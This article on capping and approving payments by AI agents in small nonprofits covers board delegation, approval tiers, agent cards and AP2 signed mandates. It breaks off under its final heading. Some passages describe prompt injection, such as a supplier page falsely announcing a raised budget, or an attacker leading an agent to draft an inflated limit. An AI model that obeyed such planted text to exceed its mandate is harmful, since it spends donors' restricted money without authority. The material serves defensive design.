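# Spending Limits and Budget Authority for AI Agents in Small Organizations

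## How small organizations authorize spending

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task over many steps and can take actions such as filling a shopping cart and placing the order. An agent has payment access when it can commit money without a person entering the payment details for that purchase. The access may be a card number stored with the agent, a login to a shop or bank, or a signed permission that a merchant's software can check. Nonprofits, clubs and congregations can now give an agent such access, and they might use it for ordinary errands such as ordering coffee for the fellowship hall, buying printer toner or hiring a bus for the youth trip.

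An agent's principal is the organization it acts for. Before handing over a card, the principal has to decide what the agent may buy, from whom, for how much, until when, and when it must stop and ask. These terms make up a spending mandate. People disagree about how to keep an agent within its mandate. Some would build the limits into the payment system, so that a charge above the limit fails. Others would have a person approve each payment, and still others would rely on the agent to act on the purpose behind its instructions. Small organizations had this problem before AI agents existed, because they have always had to let one person spend money that belongs to everyone, and many have written rules for it.

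### From the board to the buyer

In a nonprofit, the power to spend starts with the governing body, which in many organizations answers to a meeting of members. In California, the board of a public benefit corporation may delegate management to a person, a management company or a committee, but the board keeps ultimate direction of the corporation's activities (*Corporations Code section 5210*, Public.law edition). The same condition applies to religious corporations (*Corporations Code section 9210*) and to mutual benefit corporations, a form that clubs often take (*Corporations Code section 7210*). Similarly, the Irish Charities Regulator's *Internal Financial Controls Guidelines for Charities* (2017), written for small and medium charities, allows trustees to give financial tasks to particular trustees or staff, but all trustees remain jointly responsible.

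A delegation of authority formally gives a named role, such as treasurer or youth director, the power to commit money up to stated limits. The California statutes do not list software among the delegates. The natural reading is that the board delegates to an officer or employee, who then uses an AI agent within their own authority. If so, a youth director's agent should not have a higher limit than the youth director.

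California State PTA's *Approving the Budget* tells local parent-teacher groups that members adopt the budget first and authorize the spending separately. Volunteers often assume that a purchase in the budget is already approved. California State PTA's *Authorization Procedure*, from an older edition of its toolkit, shows how a local group authorizes an expense that nobody has voted on beforehand. A member who has paid for something gives the treasurer a form and a receipt. The treasurer presents the bill at a meeting, somebody moves to pay it, and those present discuss it and vote. If the executive board took the vote, the next association meeting must ratify it. The treasurer prepares a check only after the secretary has recorded the motion in the minutes and both the secretary and the president have signed the form. The check needs two authorized signatures.

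Members of a PTA adopt a budget months ahead, based on a guess about income, and vote again before the money is spent, even on a box of name tags. The later vote lets them check whether the money came in and whether they still want the purchase. The association can also release funds in advance for routine expenses over the summer, when no meeting is due. A PTA may not take on a financial obligation that runs into the next term of office, so an AI agent that accepted a two-year subscription because it was cheaper per month could break this rule even if the purchase was very small.

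Other organizations rely more on the budget. Cindy Cumfer's template *Financial Controls Policies and Procedures for Small Nonprofit Organizations*, hosted on the San Francisco city government's website, lets the treasurer authorize purchases that fit the budget, up to an amount each board sets. The board must approve anything larger or outside the budget. Foothills Unitarian Church's *2.4.3 Spending and Reserve Limits* goes further and makes the senior minister responsible for all spending. The minister must report departures from the budget of more than $50,000 and needs the board's prior approval only for those above $100,000.

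So a budget line reading "youth supplies, $1,200" gives a PTA treasurer in California no authority to spend the money, a treasurer under Cumfer's template some authority, and the minister at Foothills nearly full authority. An agent that can see only the budget spreadsheet can't tell which of these rules applies.

### Limits by role and amount

Most written policies grant spending authority in tiers. Laura Fleisher's *Expenditure Request/Reimbursement Policy* (2021) sets three tiers for Resurrection, the church she served as council treasurer. OWASP, a foundation that supports open-source software security, also sets tiers in its *Financial and Spending Authority*, but for sums far above what most clubs handle. Charity Charge, which sells payment cards to nonprofits, offers an example table that adds monthly limits, and warns that the figures will not suit everybody.

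| Source | Who may approve | One purchase | Over a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleisher | Ministry director | Up to $500, if budgeted | The ministry's budget |
| | Operations director or executive pastor | $500 to $2,500, and unbudgeted items | No figure |
| | Council treasurer | Over $2,500 | No figure |
| OWASP | Executive director alone | Up to $10,000 | Quarterly plan |
| | Executive director with treasurer or chair | $10,000 to $250,000 | Quarterly plan |
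| | Board vote | $250,000 or more | Set by the board |
| Charity Charge | Program staff | $75 | $250 a month |
| | Program manager | $250 | $1,000 a month |
| | Department director | $500 | $2,500 a month |
| | Executive director | $2,500 | Budgeted amount |

A per-transaction limit caps each payment, and so caps the loss from a single bad purchase, whether the cause is theft or a misplaced decimal point. It does not prevent twenty purchases that each fall just below it. A cumulative budget addresses that risk by limiting the total spent in a period. A staff member on Charity Charge's lowest tier can make three $75 purchases in a month, but a fourth would exceed the $250 limit. Fleisher set no monthly figure, but a ministry director can authorize only purchases within that ministry's budget, which limits total spending in much the same way but takes longer to take effect.

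OWASP applies its spending limits to the combined total of related transactions, so the executive director cannot split a $30,000 contract into three $10,000 invoices to avoid them. The board must also approve any spending that exceeds the quarterly plan by more than 10%. The executive director may delegate spending authority to others within the same limits.

Readers of these documents must use common sense where spending tiers meet. Fleisher's first tier runs up to $500 and the second starts at $500, so a purchase of exactly $500 belongs to both. OWASP's tiers overlap in the same way at $10,000 and $250,000. Colleagues can settle the question with a short message, but software that enforces a limit needs a rule, written in advance, for which tier applies.

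Policies also usually restrict more than the amount spent. ECFA's *Credit Card Sample Policies and Procedures for Churches*, from an accreditation body for evangelical organizations, ties each card's limit to the holder's position. It forbids some purchases at any price, including alcohol and tobacco, and bars using the card for capital equipment over $5,000. Cumfer's list of forbidden purchases includes cash advances and anything from a business the cardholder owns, unless the board has approved it beforehand. Such rules address embarrassment and self-dealing, which can occur even with a $20 purchase.

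Fleisher also required staff to post each request in Slack before buying, with the item and its purpose, the cost, the budget line, the vendor, the date, and the names of the requester and approver. The approver can use these details to catch a sensible purchase charged to the wrong budget line.

### Dividing the work between people

Separation of duties means that no one person orders something, pays for it, and reconciles the account (compares the organization's records with the bank's). Organizations separate these tasks because someone who did all three could take money, or make an honest mistake, without anyone else looking at the transaction.

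Cumfer wrote her template for nonprofits without a financial administrator. She divides the work into four roles: custody, authorization, execution and monitoring. A secretary and a treasurer share these roles, though any two competent, unrelated people can fill in for them. The treasurer first checks the arithmetic on a bill, confirms that the goods arrived, compares the expense with the budget and any grant conditions, and initials the bill. The secretary, who alone has access to the blank checks, then prepares the payment. A board-appointed signer compares the check with the initialed invoice. If their dates are more than 60 days apart, the signer must get the treasurer's written approval, because the organization may already have paid an old invoice. The bank sends its statement to the treasurer, who reconciles it within seven days.

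The treasurer may not sign checks under this scheme, and Cumfer prefers that the secretary not sign them either, so in practice the two-person arrangement needs a third person to sign. The treasurer also both approves bills and later reviews the bank statement, so a treasurer who approved a false invoice would also be responsible for finding it.

The *Local Church Audit Guide* (2021), from the United Methodist Church's finance agency, GCFA, has the treasurer make payments and someone else approve the invoices. It also has a person other than the treasurer review the bank reconciliation at least twice a year. The current edition of the *Book of Discipline*, the denomination's rulebook, keeps the treasurer separate from the financial secretary, who records contributions. The two should not be close relatives, and immediate family of the appointed clergy may not hold either post.

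An agent that chooses a vendor, pays, and files the receipt in the accounts has done three of these jobs in about a minute. A person has to keep the monitoring role, and that person needs a record that the agent did not write. Cumfer's arrangement for online banking provides one by giving the treasurer read-only access to the account. The treasurer then checks the bank's entries against the vendors' statements from time to time.

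Her template rules out debit cards and allows credit cards only where the board finds a compelling need, with limits per purchase and per month. The cardholder emails the treasurer the date, vendor and amount after every use. She also bans signing blank checks in advance, because a bank may charge the account for any check with a valid signature. Storing a card number with an agent is close to giving it a signed blank check if the account has no limit of its own, although the rules for disputing a card charge differ.

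Dual approval requires two people to agree before a payment goes out. A second approver can stop a bad payment that reconciliation would find only weeks later. Organizations differ on when to require one. California's PTAs need two signatures on every check. Church Law & Tax's *Best Practices for Managing Church Finances and Controlling Expenses* advises requiring a second signature above a threshold of perhaps $500, $1,000 or $5,000, depending on the size of the church. One signature may be enough for most checks if an administrator already approves purchases and the treasurer approves check requests.

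The Charities Regulator also expects two people to authorize any change to a supplier's bank details. Someone who alters an account number can divert a genuine payment to a stranger, and no spending limit would catch it because the amount is correct and within budget.

As a second check, OWASP sends payments within the limits to its chair and treasurer before final processing. Either can veto a payment by email within 72 hours, and if neither replies, it counts as approved. A payment can therefore go through while an officer is on vacation, when an ordinary two-signature rule would hold it up. This keeps suppliers happy and asks little of busy volunteers, but the record may not show whether the officers examined a payment or never opened it. Two officers can também review a handful of payments a week properly, but an agent could send them dozens.

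### Gifts with a condition attached

A restricted fund is money that the organization may use only for the purpose its donor set. Limits on amounts do not reduce the risk of spending it on something else. For example, spending $40 from the organ fund on hallway paint would be within the limit for every tier in the table above.

GCFA distinguishes a donor's restriction from a designation, which the church's own council makes by voting to set money aside. The council can undo its designation with another vote, but it can change a donor's restriction only by other means, if at all. However, the same denomination's *Book of Discipline* uses "designated for specific causes" to describe contributions whose purpose the donor chose, and the church must follow that choice. A person new to the job, or an agent reading account names, could see the label "designated" and misjudge who can change the money's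 use.

The Charities Regulator calls for a separate accounting code for each restricted fund and at least two people to authorize any movement of the money. Cumfer's procedure starts when the gift arrives. The organization keeps every letter in which a donor states a condition, and someone writes to the donor to confirm any condition mentioned in conversation. Otherwise only the treasurer knows about the restriction, and neither a successor nor an AI agent can look it up. Fleisher applied the same dollar tiers to dedicated funds as to ordinary budgeted items, so the approver has to judge from the request whether the spending fits the fund's purpose.

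### What the fraud figures show

The largest recent body of data comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The ACFE surveyed certified examiners online between July and September 2025 and asked each to describe the largest insider fraud case they had investigated since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses, including 2,402 usable ones from 143 countries and territories.

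Nonprofits made up 10% of the cases and had a median loss of $69,000, compared with $104,000 across all cases. The middle half of nonprofit losses fell between $15,000 and $175,000. ACFE also sorted cases by field of work, and the 82 from religious, charitable or social services had a median loss of $76,000. Of these, 37% involved corruption, 27% billing schemes such as false invoices, 24% fraudulent expense claims and 15% tampering with checks or other payments.

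These figures don't show how often nonprofits suffer fraud, and Fortune (2026) reported that no clear data on that exist. The medians are probably too high because examiners described their largest case. A garden club that lost $900 to its treasurer and never hired an examiner is unlikely to be in the sample.

The findings on controls are more useful here, though they cover victim organizations of every kind with fewer than 100 employees, including businesses. Only 41% of these had management review, in which managers regularly check accounts and transactions, compared with 79% of larger victims. External auditors examined the accounts of 51%, compared with 91% of larger victims, and only 17% actively monitored transaction data, compared with 58%. Across organizations of all sizes, examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and in another 19% somebody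 had overridden existing controls.

Victim organizations with management review had a median loss of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without it. Organizations that review their books also differ from the rest in other ways, so review may explain only part of the gap. ACFE also found a median loss of $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more colluded. This fits with Cumfer and the Methodists, who insist on people who are not related to each other.

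All of these cases involve theft, so they don't measure how often volunteers or agents make honest mistakes. They are indirectly relevant to agents because a small organization that gives an agent a card will often have nobody assigned to review the transactions.

### Few people, and new ones every year

The standard controls require more people than many small organizations have. GCFA acknowledges that a church of 10 to 20 members may not be able to implement ideal controls and asks its leaders to concentrate on the main risks. It also lets a volunteer from another church do the yearly audit, which is an inexpensive way to get an independent reviewer. The same arrangement could work equally well for an agent's purchases. Other nonprofits also rely on volunteers for much of their work. Independent Sector, a US coalition of nonprofits, reported in 2025 that three in four nonprofits call volunteers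 important to their operations, while census data suggest that formal volunteering is declining.

When officers change, National PTA (2018) tells the incoming ones to change the signatures on the bank accounts at once so that their predecessors lose access, and warns that the bank may want a letter from the outgoing treasurer or president. The Charities Regulator says a charity should also cancel a departing person's card and promptly update its online banking logins and passwords. An agent creates further access that isn't on the bank's list of signatories. A card number saved in the agent's settings, or a shop account under the former treasurer's email address, can keep working after the bank has the new signatures.

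Shared passwords also weaken the other controls. If the president and the treasurer use one banking login, the bank cannot tell whether two people approved a payment or one person approved it twice. If the treasurer gives that login to an agent, the agent's payments look like the treasurer's own, and the agent may be able to give both approvals.

Donors are mostly absent when an organization spends their money. If an agent overspends, a shop owner loses the shop's money, but a congregation loses what its members gave for the roof or the food pantry and still owes those donors the use they asked for. The money may not be recovered, since 56% of the fraud victims in ACFE's survey, which covered organizations of all types and sizes, got nothing back.

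## The case for limits enforced by the payment system

An organization that may never recover misspent money has good reason to stop a bad payment before it leaves the account. A congregation could tell its agent to spend no more than $200 on the youth picnic and trust it to comply, or it could give the agent a card that declines any charge taking the total above $200. People who favor the card argue that ordinary software, which the agent cannot alter, should check every spending limit. The agent still picks the shop, compares prices and fills the cart, but it does not decide whether the payment is within the limit.

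### Why an instruction may not hold

Payment software only has to compare two numbers to enforce a limit, but an agent's language model has to interpret an instruction before it can follow it. "No more than $200" may or may not include tax and delivery, and "for the picnic" may or may not cover a cooler that the youth group will use all summer. The model can also interpret the same sentence differently on different occasions, because its output is partly random.

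*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of research on agents, argues for keeping the model's proposals separate from the decision to allow them. In its scheme, the model proposes an action, the software around it applies the organization's policy, and the outside service, such as a bank, gives the final authorization.

Even a small error rate matters when an agent buys often. Zhu and Cai note that if a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. If an agent respects its limit on 99% of purchases, its chance of making 100 purchases without a breach is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A club that orders twice a week makes about 100 purchases in a year.

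Somebody may also try to mislead the agent through prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. For example, a line on a supplier's site might announce that the treasurer has raised the budget. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents within their permissions, says that contextual information can inform a decision without itself granting authority. A message about a bigger budget may be a reason to ask the treasurer, but it should not change the limit. A card system meets this condition easily because the message is not an input to it.

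Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for proving to shops and payment companies what an agent's user has authorized. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and tells designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. One of its principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action," requires a payment to rest on signed proof of what the user agreed to, because a model's interpretation is too uncertain.

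Card limits and AP2 use ordinary, non-AI software to enforce the user's rules, but many agents work differently. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) classifies permission systems by how they enforce those rules. Some have no known enforcement and depend on the agent's best efforts. Others use a second AI model as a guard, whose verdicts can also vary. In some designs an AI model writes the code that enforces the rules, and in others ordinary software does all the enforcing.

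### Cards made for agents

Mercury, a financial technology company with a banking platform for businesses, launched cards for agents in August 2026, as Bacudo reported in *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards* (2026). The company's help page, Mercury's *Agent cards*, explains how they work:

1. An administrator, or a colleague with permission to manage cards, opens Mercury's web or mobile app and creates a virtual card, which has a number but no plastic. This person ticks a box marking it as an agent card and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit.
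2. The agent retrieves the card number, expiration date and security code through Mercury's API (an interface for other programs) or a command-line tool.
3. The agent enters these details at the checkout of an online shop that takes Mastercard. Nobody has to approve the purchase.
4. Mercury's system applies the limit to the charge. The agent cannot raise the limit, and only a person in the app can change it.
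5. If something looks wrong, a person can freeze or cancel the card at once. The agent cannot unfreeze it.

The agent can read card numbers only for the agent cards that someone has given it. Mercury also separates the power to create cards from the power to use them. Through the API, an agent can create ordinary virtual cards but cannot read their numbers, and it cannot create agent cards, the only kind whose numbers it can read. If it could both create a card and read its number, it could issue itself a new card whenever the old one ran out.

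The treasurer can therefore calculate the most that agents could spend. Three cards with monthly limits of $200 each expose the organization to at most $600 a month, even if a web page has fooled all three agents. Once an agent retrieves a card number, Mercury no longer protects the copy stored where the agent runs, which may include the AI company's systems. A thief who copied the number still couldn't spend more than the card's limit.

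A $500 monthly limit does not cap individual purchases, so an agent could spend the whole amount on the first day. The help page describes only limits on amounts, but *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that a company can also control eligible merchants and spending categories. An organization whose mandate depends on a payee list should check whether the app offers these controls before relying on it.

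Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, also restricts the kinds of merchants agents can buy from. Its *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 blocked merchant category codes, the four-digit numbers that describe a merchant's line of business. The blocked categories include betting, dating services, securities brokers, cigar stores and pharmacies.

A merchant's category is only a rough guide to what it sells. ECFA's sample church policy forbids alcohol and tobacco at any price, but Ramp's list has no code for liquor stores or supermarkets. The list would also stop a youth director's agent from buying bandages at a pharmacy before a camping trip.

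Ramp intends its agent cards for one-time purchases, with new card details at each checkout. It does not support later charges by a merchant to a saved card, so a subscription would fail at its first renewal. This could help a PTA that is not allowed to take on obligations beyond its officers' term, although an agent could still pay for two years up front. The cards also do not support 3D Secure, an extra identity check on online card payments in the European Economic Area, the UK and several other places. For a charity in Ireland, they might fail at many local shops.

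Stripe, an online payments company, sells tools that other companies can use to build such cards. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that developers who use Stripe's Issuing for agents can set permissions on each card, add fraud checks at authorization, watch card activity in real time and issue single-use cards. Developers have more choice than Mercury or Ramp customers, but they must choose sensible limits and make sure the agent cannot change them.

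Products also differ on whether an agent may create its own cards. Corpay, a business payments company, lets approved agents do so within the company's existing controls, according to *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (Bacudo, 2026). For a club with one volunteer treasurer, Mercury's rule is easier to supervise because the treasurer knows how many agent cards exist.

### Signed mandates in AP2

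A card limit covers whatever the agent buys with the card. AP2 can also restrict the agent to particular goods from particular shops. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported that Google had donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for logging in and proving identity. The alliance announced the donation on April 28, 2026, and says members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group.

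Version 0.2, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a wallet app, that shows users what they are about to authorize and obtains their consent.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment and decides whether the agent may use it.
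- The merchant sells the goods and checks that the agent has permission to buy them.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.

One company can fill several roles. A merchant, payment processor or credential provider may use a language model to communicate, but the trusted surface may not. Whoever checks a mandate must use deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input.

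AP2 uses two kinds of signed mandate. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check the payment mandate, which covers the money. A user who will be away signs open mandates, which set limits but do not specify a final cart. Once the agent has found something suitable, it prepares closed mandates for that exact cart and price. A user who is present can sign the closed mandates directly.

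Suppose that a hiking club's treasurer wants a first-aid kit, either of two models, from either of two outdoor shops, for no more than $80. If the companies involved supported AP2, an unattended purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the two models and the two shops, and an open payment mandate with the $80 maximum and the same shops as allowed payees.
2. The trusted surface displays both drafts. The treasurer reads them and confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface adds a cryptographic signature using a key that the agent does not control. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
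3. The treasurer goes to work. The agent finds one of the kits for $74, and the shop sends back a signed checkout with the item and price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the checkout. If anyone changes the cart, the codes no longer match.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and compares the $74 with the limit. It then returns a payment token, a stand-in for the card number. If the kit cost $84, it would return a signed error and no token.
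6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the model, the quantity and its own name against the treasurer's limits, and then starts the payment.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. It signs a payment receipt for the agent, the credential provider and the network, and the shop signs a separate checkout receipt for the agent.

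The agent cannot alter these receipts without invalidating the signatures, so they give the treasurer better evidence than the agent's summary. But the shop sends the checkout receipt only to the agent, which might lose it or fail to pass it on. A treasurer reviewing the month's purchases should get the payment receipts from the credential provider and ask the shop for any missing checkout receipts.

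### Which limits a payment mandate can carry

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints and a rule for evaluating each one.

| Constraint | Rule |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment must fall between an optional minimum and a maximum, in the stated currency |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate must not exceed the maximum |
| Recurrence | Enough time must have passed since the last payment, and the number of payments must not exceed any stated maximum |
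| Allowed payees | The payee must be on the list |
| Execution date | The payment date must fall within the stated window |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account must be on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment must be on the list |
| Reference | The payment must belong to the linked checkout mandate |

Several of these match the limits in ordinary delegations of authority. An amount range with a maximum is a per-transaction limit, and a budget is a cumulative limit if someone keeps an accurate running total. A mandate can also have an expiration time, which AP2 recommends setting as early as the task allows.

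Monthly limits are harder to set with a mandate. Charity Charge's example table gives program staff limits of $75 per purchase and $250 a month. The budget constraint covers the life of the mandate and does not reset each month, and a monthly recurrence would allow only one purchase a month. The treasurer would therefore have to sign a new $250 mandate every month, with a $75 maximum per payment and recurrence set to "on demand." A Mercury card is easier for the monthly total because it can have a monthly limit, but Mercury's help page lists no per-purchase limit.

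### Dollars or cents

As of late August 2026, the AP2 documentation was inconsistent about the units for some limits. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. That figure is probably meant to be $100.50, but software that accepted the decimal and read it as cents would allow only about one dollar. A longer sample mandate on the same page clearly uses cents, with a maximum of 20000 and a payment of 19900 for sneakers that cost $199.

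The budget constraint doesn't specify a unit, and its example value is 1000.00. If the treasurer's software wrote a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and the credential provider's software read it in dollars, the agent would have a budget of $100,000. If the treasurer's software wrote the budget in dollars and the provider's software read it in cents, purchases would stop after $10. The treasurer would notice the $10 limit on the first day, but might not notice the $100,000 budget until the money was gone.

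*Rethinking Access Control* warns of this kind of problem, arguing that restrictions must keep their meaning as they pass between systems. A fixed rule on units would remove the problem in AP2. Until AP2 has one, an organization should test a new limit with a payment slightly above it and make sure the payment fails. The same test is sensible for any card.

### Who writes the limits

AP2 keeps the agent from changing a mandate after the treasurer signs it, but the agent writes the first draft. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies a circularity in letting the model that needs permission write the rules, because an attacker who manipulates the model may get it to write generous ones. For example, a web page could cause the hiking club's agent to draft a limit of $800. AP2 relies on the treasurer to spot the extra zero on the trusted surface.

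Having a person approve, narrow or reject the draft reduces the circularity but takes effort, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* acknowledges. It also suggests pre-approved templates for common tasks. These are less flexible but easier to check. Templates should suit small organizations, which tend to buy the same things every year. A board could turn each tier of its delegation of authority into a template and let the agent fill in only the item and the shop.

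People do not always write good rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three groups of participants controlling agents. One group approved every action, one relied on a model to review actions, and one wrote standing rules about which consequences to allow. Agents under the standing rules took more actions outside their assigned task than those in either of the other groups, while all three groups completed most of the required work.

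The experiment is evidence that rules set in advance do not always give stronger control, because software can perfectly enforce a rule that is too generous. But participants had to anticipate many kinds of consequences, and most treasurers would find it easier to choose a maximum dollar amount. The result therefore applies more to broad rules, such as "allow purchases for events," than to caps.

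### How much and where, but not what for

The main objection to payment limits is that they don't account for the purpose of a purchase. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. A congregation might hold one restricted fund for youth work and another for its building. If its agent buys $150 of lumber at a hardware store, the card system can check the amount and the type of store, but not whether the lumber is for the youth group's raised garden beds or the vestry floor, and so which fund should pay.

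Card payments do not routinely carry information about what a customer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, has released for comment a draft framework that would let the companies handling an agent's card payment look up the customer's authorization. But if the authorization specified only "hardware, up to $200," they would still not know which fund the congregation meant to use.

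AP2's checkout mandates do better because they can specify the acceptable products and quantities. A mandate for six cedar boards from one store rules out many wrong purchases. But the congregation could use the same boards for either project, and the mandate doesn't determine which.

Separate cards for separate funds would solve part of the problem. The treasurer could create a Mercury card for the youth fund, set its limit below the fund's balance and give the youth director's agent only that card. The bookkeeper would charge everything on the card to the youth fund. This would keep the agent from spending the building fund, but the agent could still spend youth money on floorboards.

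### What a purpose constraint would need

AP2 allows people to define new types of constraint, so its supporters can answer that one could cover a congregation's rules about restricted funds. AP2 requires each new type to have a unique name, a schema and an evaluation algorithm. The schema lists the fields and marks which ones the agent may hide from the companies checking the mandate. For a restricted fund, the fields might be the fund's accounting code and the uses its donor allowed.

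The evaluation algorithm is much harder to write. It has to be deterministic code that returns a yes or no from the facts available to it. If a donor gave money "to help our young people grow in faith," no simple program can decide whether a table tennis table qualifies. A committee could decide such cases beforehand and list the approved products, but AP2's constraint on items already allows for that. A language model could judge each purchase, but this would bring back the uncertainty that AP2 is meant to avoid and break its rule requiring deterministic code.

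A more practical constraint might require a signed statement from the treasurer's accounting system assigning the order to the youth fund. Ordinary code could check the signature, the order number and the fund's remaining balance. The agent could not then charge the building fund just because that fund had more money. The check would prove that somebody with authority had chosen the fund. That person might have chosen wrongly, but most small organizations have no better check on their human buyers.

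Payment companies would also have to support the new constraint. AP2 requires software to treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed. This is safe because a company without that support would refuse the payment rather than ignore the donor's condition. It may also return an error that brings the treasurer back to approve the purchase in person. But until support became common, an agent with such a mandate could rarely buy anything unattended.

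One congregation is unlikely to persuade card networks to change their software. A denomination or a maker of church accounting software would have a better chance, perhaps through FIDO's working group. The software maker could also act as the credential provider and do the fund check itself, though the payment processor might need to recognize the constraint too.

### What a small organization can get

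Agent cards are on sale to businesses. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the companies offering them. A small incorporated nonprofit has the best chance with a product like Mercury's, because its treasurer can set the limit in an app without a programmer, though somebody must still connect the agent to the card. Mercury's help page offers the cards to "Mercury Business customers" and does not mention nonprofits or unincorporated clubs. A nonprofit should ask whether it qualifies before its board votes on a policy, and an unregistered club should not count on getting an account. Ramp's cards also require a business account and a policy that covers the whole business.

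Stripe's Issuing for agents is too much work for most volunteers because somebody has to build and maintain software on top of it. But Hill expects companies that sell software to a particular trade to issue agent cards to their small-business customers, and a maker of membership software could do the same for clubs.

AP2 is a technical standard, not a service a treasurer can sign up for, and a purchase needs an agent, a credential provider and a merchant that all support it. The sample agents in AP2's documentation use mock payment companies so that developers can try the protocol without moving money. According to the documentation, shoppers will delegate whole purchases to agents "in the near future." A small organization can use AP2's list of constraints now as a guide to writing a mandate, but it will need a card or wallet to enforce the limits.

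Giving an agent an ordinary card number instead, as some clubs may be tempted to do, is becoming less dependable. JPMorgan Chase is blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers were already giving agents the company's virtual cards before it launched agent cards, PYMNTS reported.

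For an unincorporated club, the most accessible choice is probably Stripe's Link wallet, which is for individual consumers. An officer connects an agent to the wallet, and the agent can request a one-time card or token restricted by amount, currency and merchant. The agent never receives the underlying card or bank details. At launch, a person had to approve every request. Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without approval. The wallet belongs to the officer, not the club, so the club would have to remove its card from the wallet and disconnect the agent when that officer steps down.

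## The case for a person approving each payment

Link's wallet prompts its owner to approve every purchase, and many treasurers would want the same from any agent that spends a club's money. The agent may search, compare prices, fill the cart and draft the payment, but a person releases the money.

When a person approves each payment, someone is accountable for it. Members can ask a treasurer at the annual meeting why the club paid $600 for a bouncy castle, and they can elect somebody else. They could switch an agent off, but they would still want to know who let it spend. It is also easier to decline a wrong item before payment than to ask for a refund after finding it on the bank statement. The person approving may also know which fund a purchase belongs to, and a card limit cannot check that.

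*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on websites with manipulative designs, found that some participants were willing to delegate procedural chores but not financial transactions, because they feared overspending.

### Drafts, requests and vetoes

In the simplest version, the agent has no payment access. The agent fills a cart or drafts a bill payment, and the treasurer logs in, checks it and pays. This works with most shops and banks, provided the treasurer pays before the price changes.

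Link moves the decision to the account holder's phone. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, written for developers, and Link's help page describe the process:

1. The agent finds the item and sends Link a spend request with an amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters. For an ordinary card purchase, it also names the shop.
2. The account holder sees the request, along with any itemized list the agent chose to include.
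3. The account holder approves with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. Link does not accept a password, because it wants only a human to be able to approve.
4. Link gives the agent a one-time card or token for that purchase.
5. If shipping or tax raises the total above the approved amount, the agent has to ask again.

If the account holder doesn't answer a request, it expires and no money moves. Stripe allows 30 minutes to respond, while Link's help page lists the limit as 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another. A treasurer who teaches school all day will miss some requests with either limit.

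The approval covers only the amount. Link holds users responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it differs from the product they saw. A treasurer who approves $74 for a first-aid kit could receive a $70 camping stove, and would have to take that up with the shop or the agent's maker.

Hill mentioned looser controls at the April 2026 launch, but in late November Link's help page still listed approval as a requirement for every purchase, and Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* still described customers approving each one. In early December, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertised a second option, to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest." Either the option is new or Link advertised it before it was available. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that about 200 agents used Link by October, so a club should check what its own agent offers. For example, Stripe announced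 in September that Meta's assistant Muse asks the user to approve the total of every purchase.

Other products require approval only above a threshold. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* combines a per-purchase limit, a budget and a vendor list with an approval step for large amounts. Lightspark's *update agent policy* defines one mode in which the agent acts alone and another in which a person must approve every action, and the policy can also include a threshold. An approval threshold needs to be lower than any hard limit on each payment. A sample policy from Lightspark has a per-transaction limit of 50,000 and an approval threshold of 100,000, so no payment could reach the threshold if the limit blocks everything above it.

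A payment can also go ahead unless somebody objects in time, as under OWASP's 72-hour veto. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown of this kind for reversible actions. It would suit an order of folding chairs that the shop will take back, but would be a poor choice for a bank transfer to a new supplier, because the treasurer might be on a plane and unable to object in time.

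### One approval, one payment

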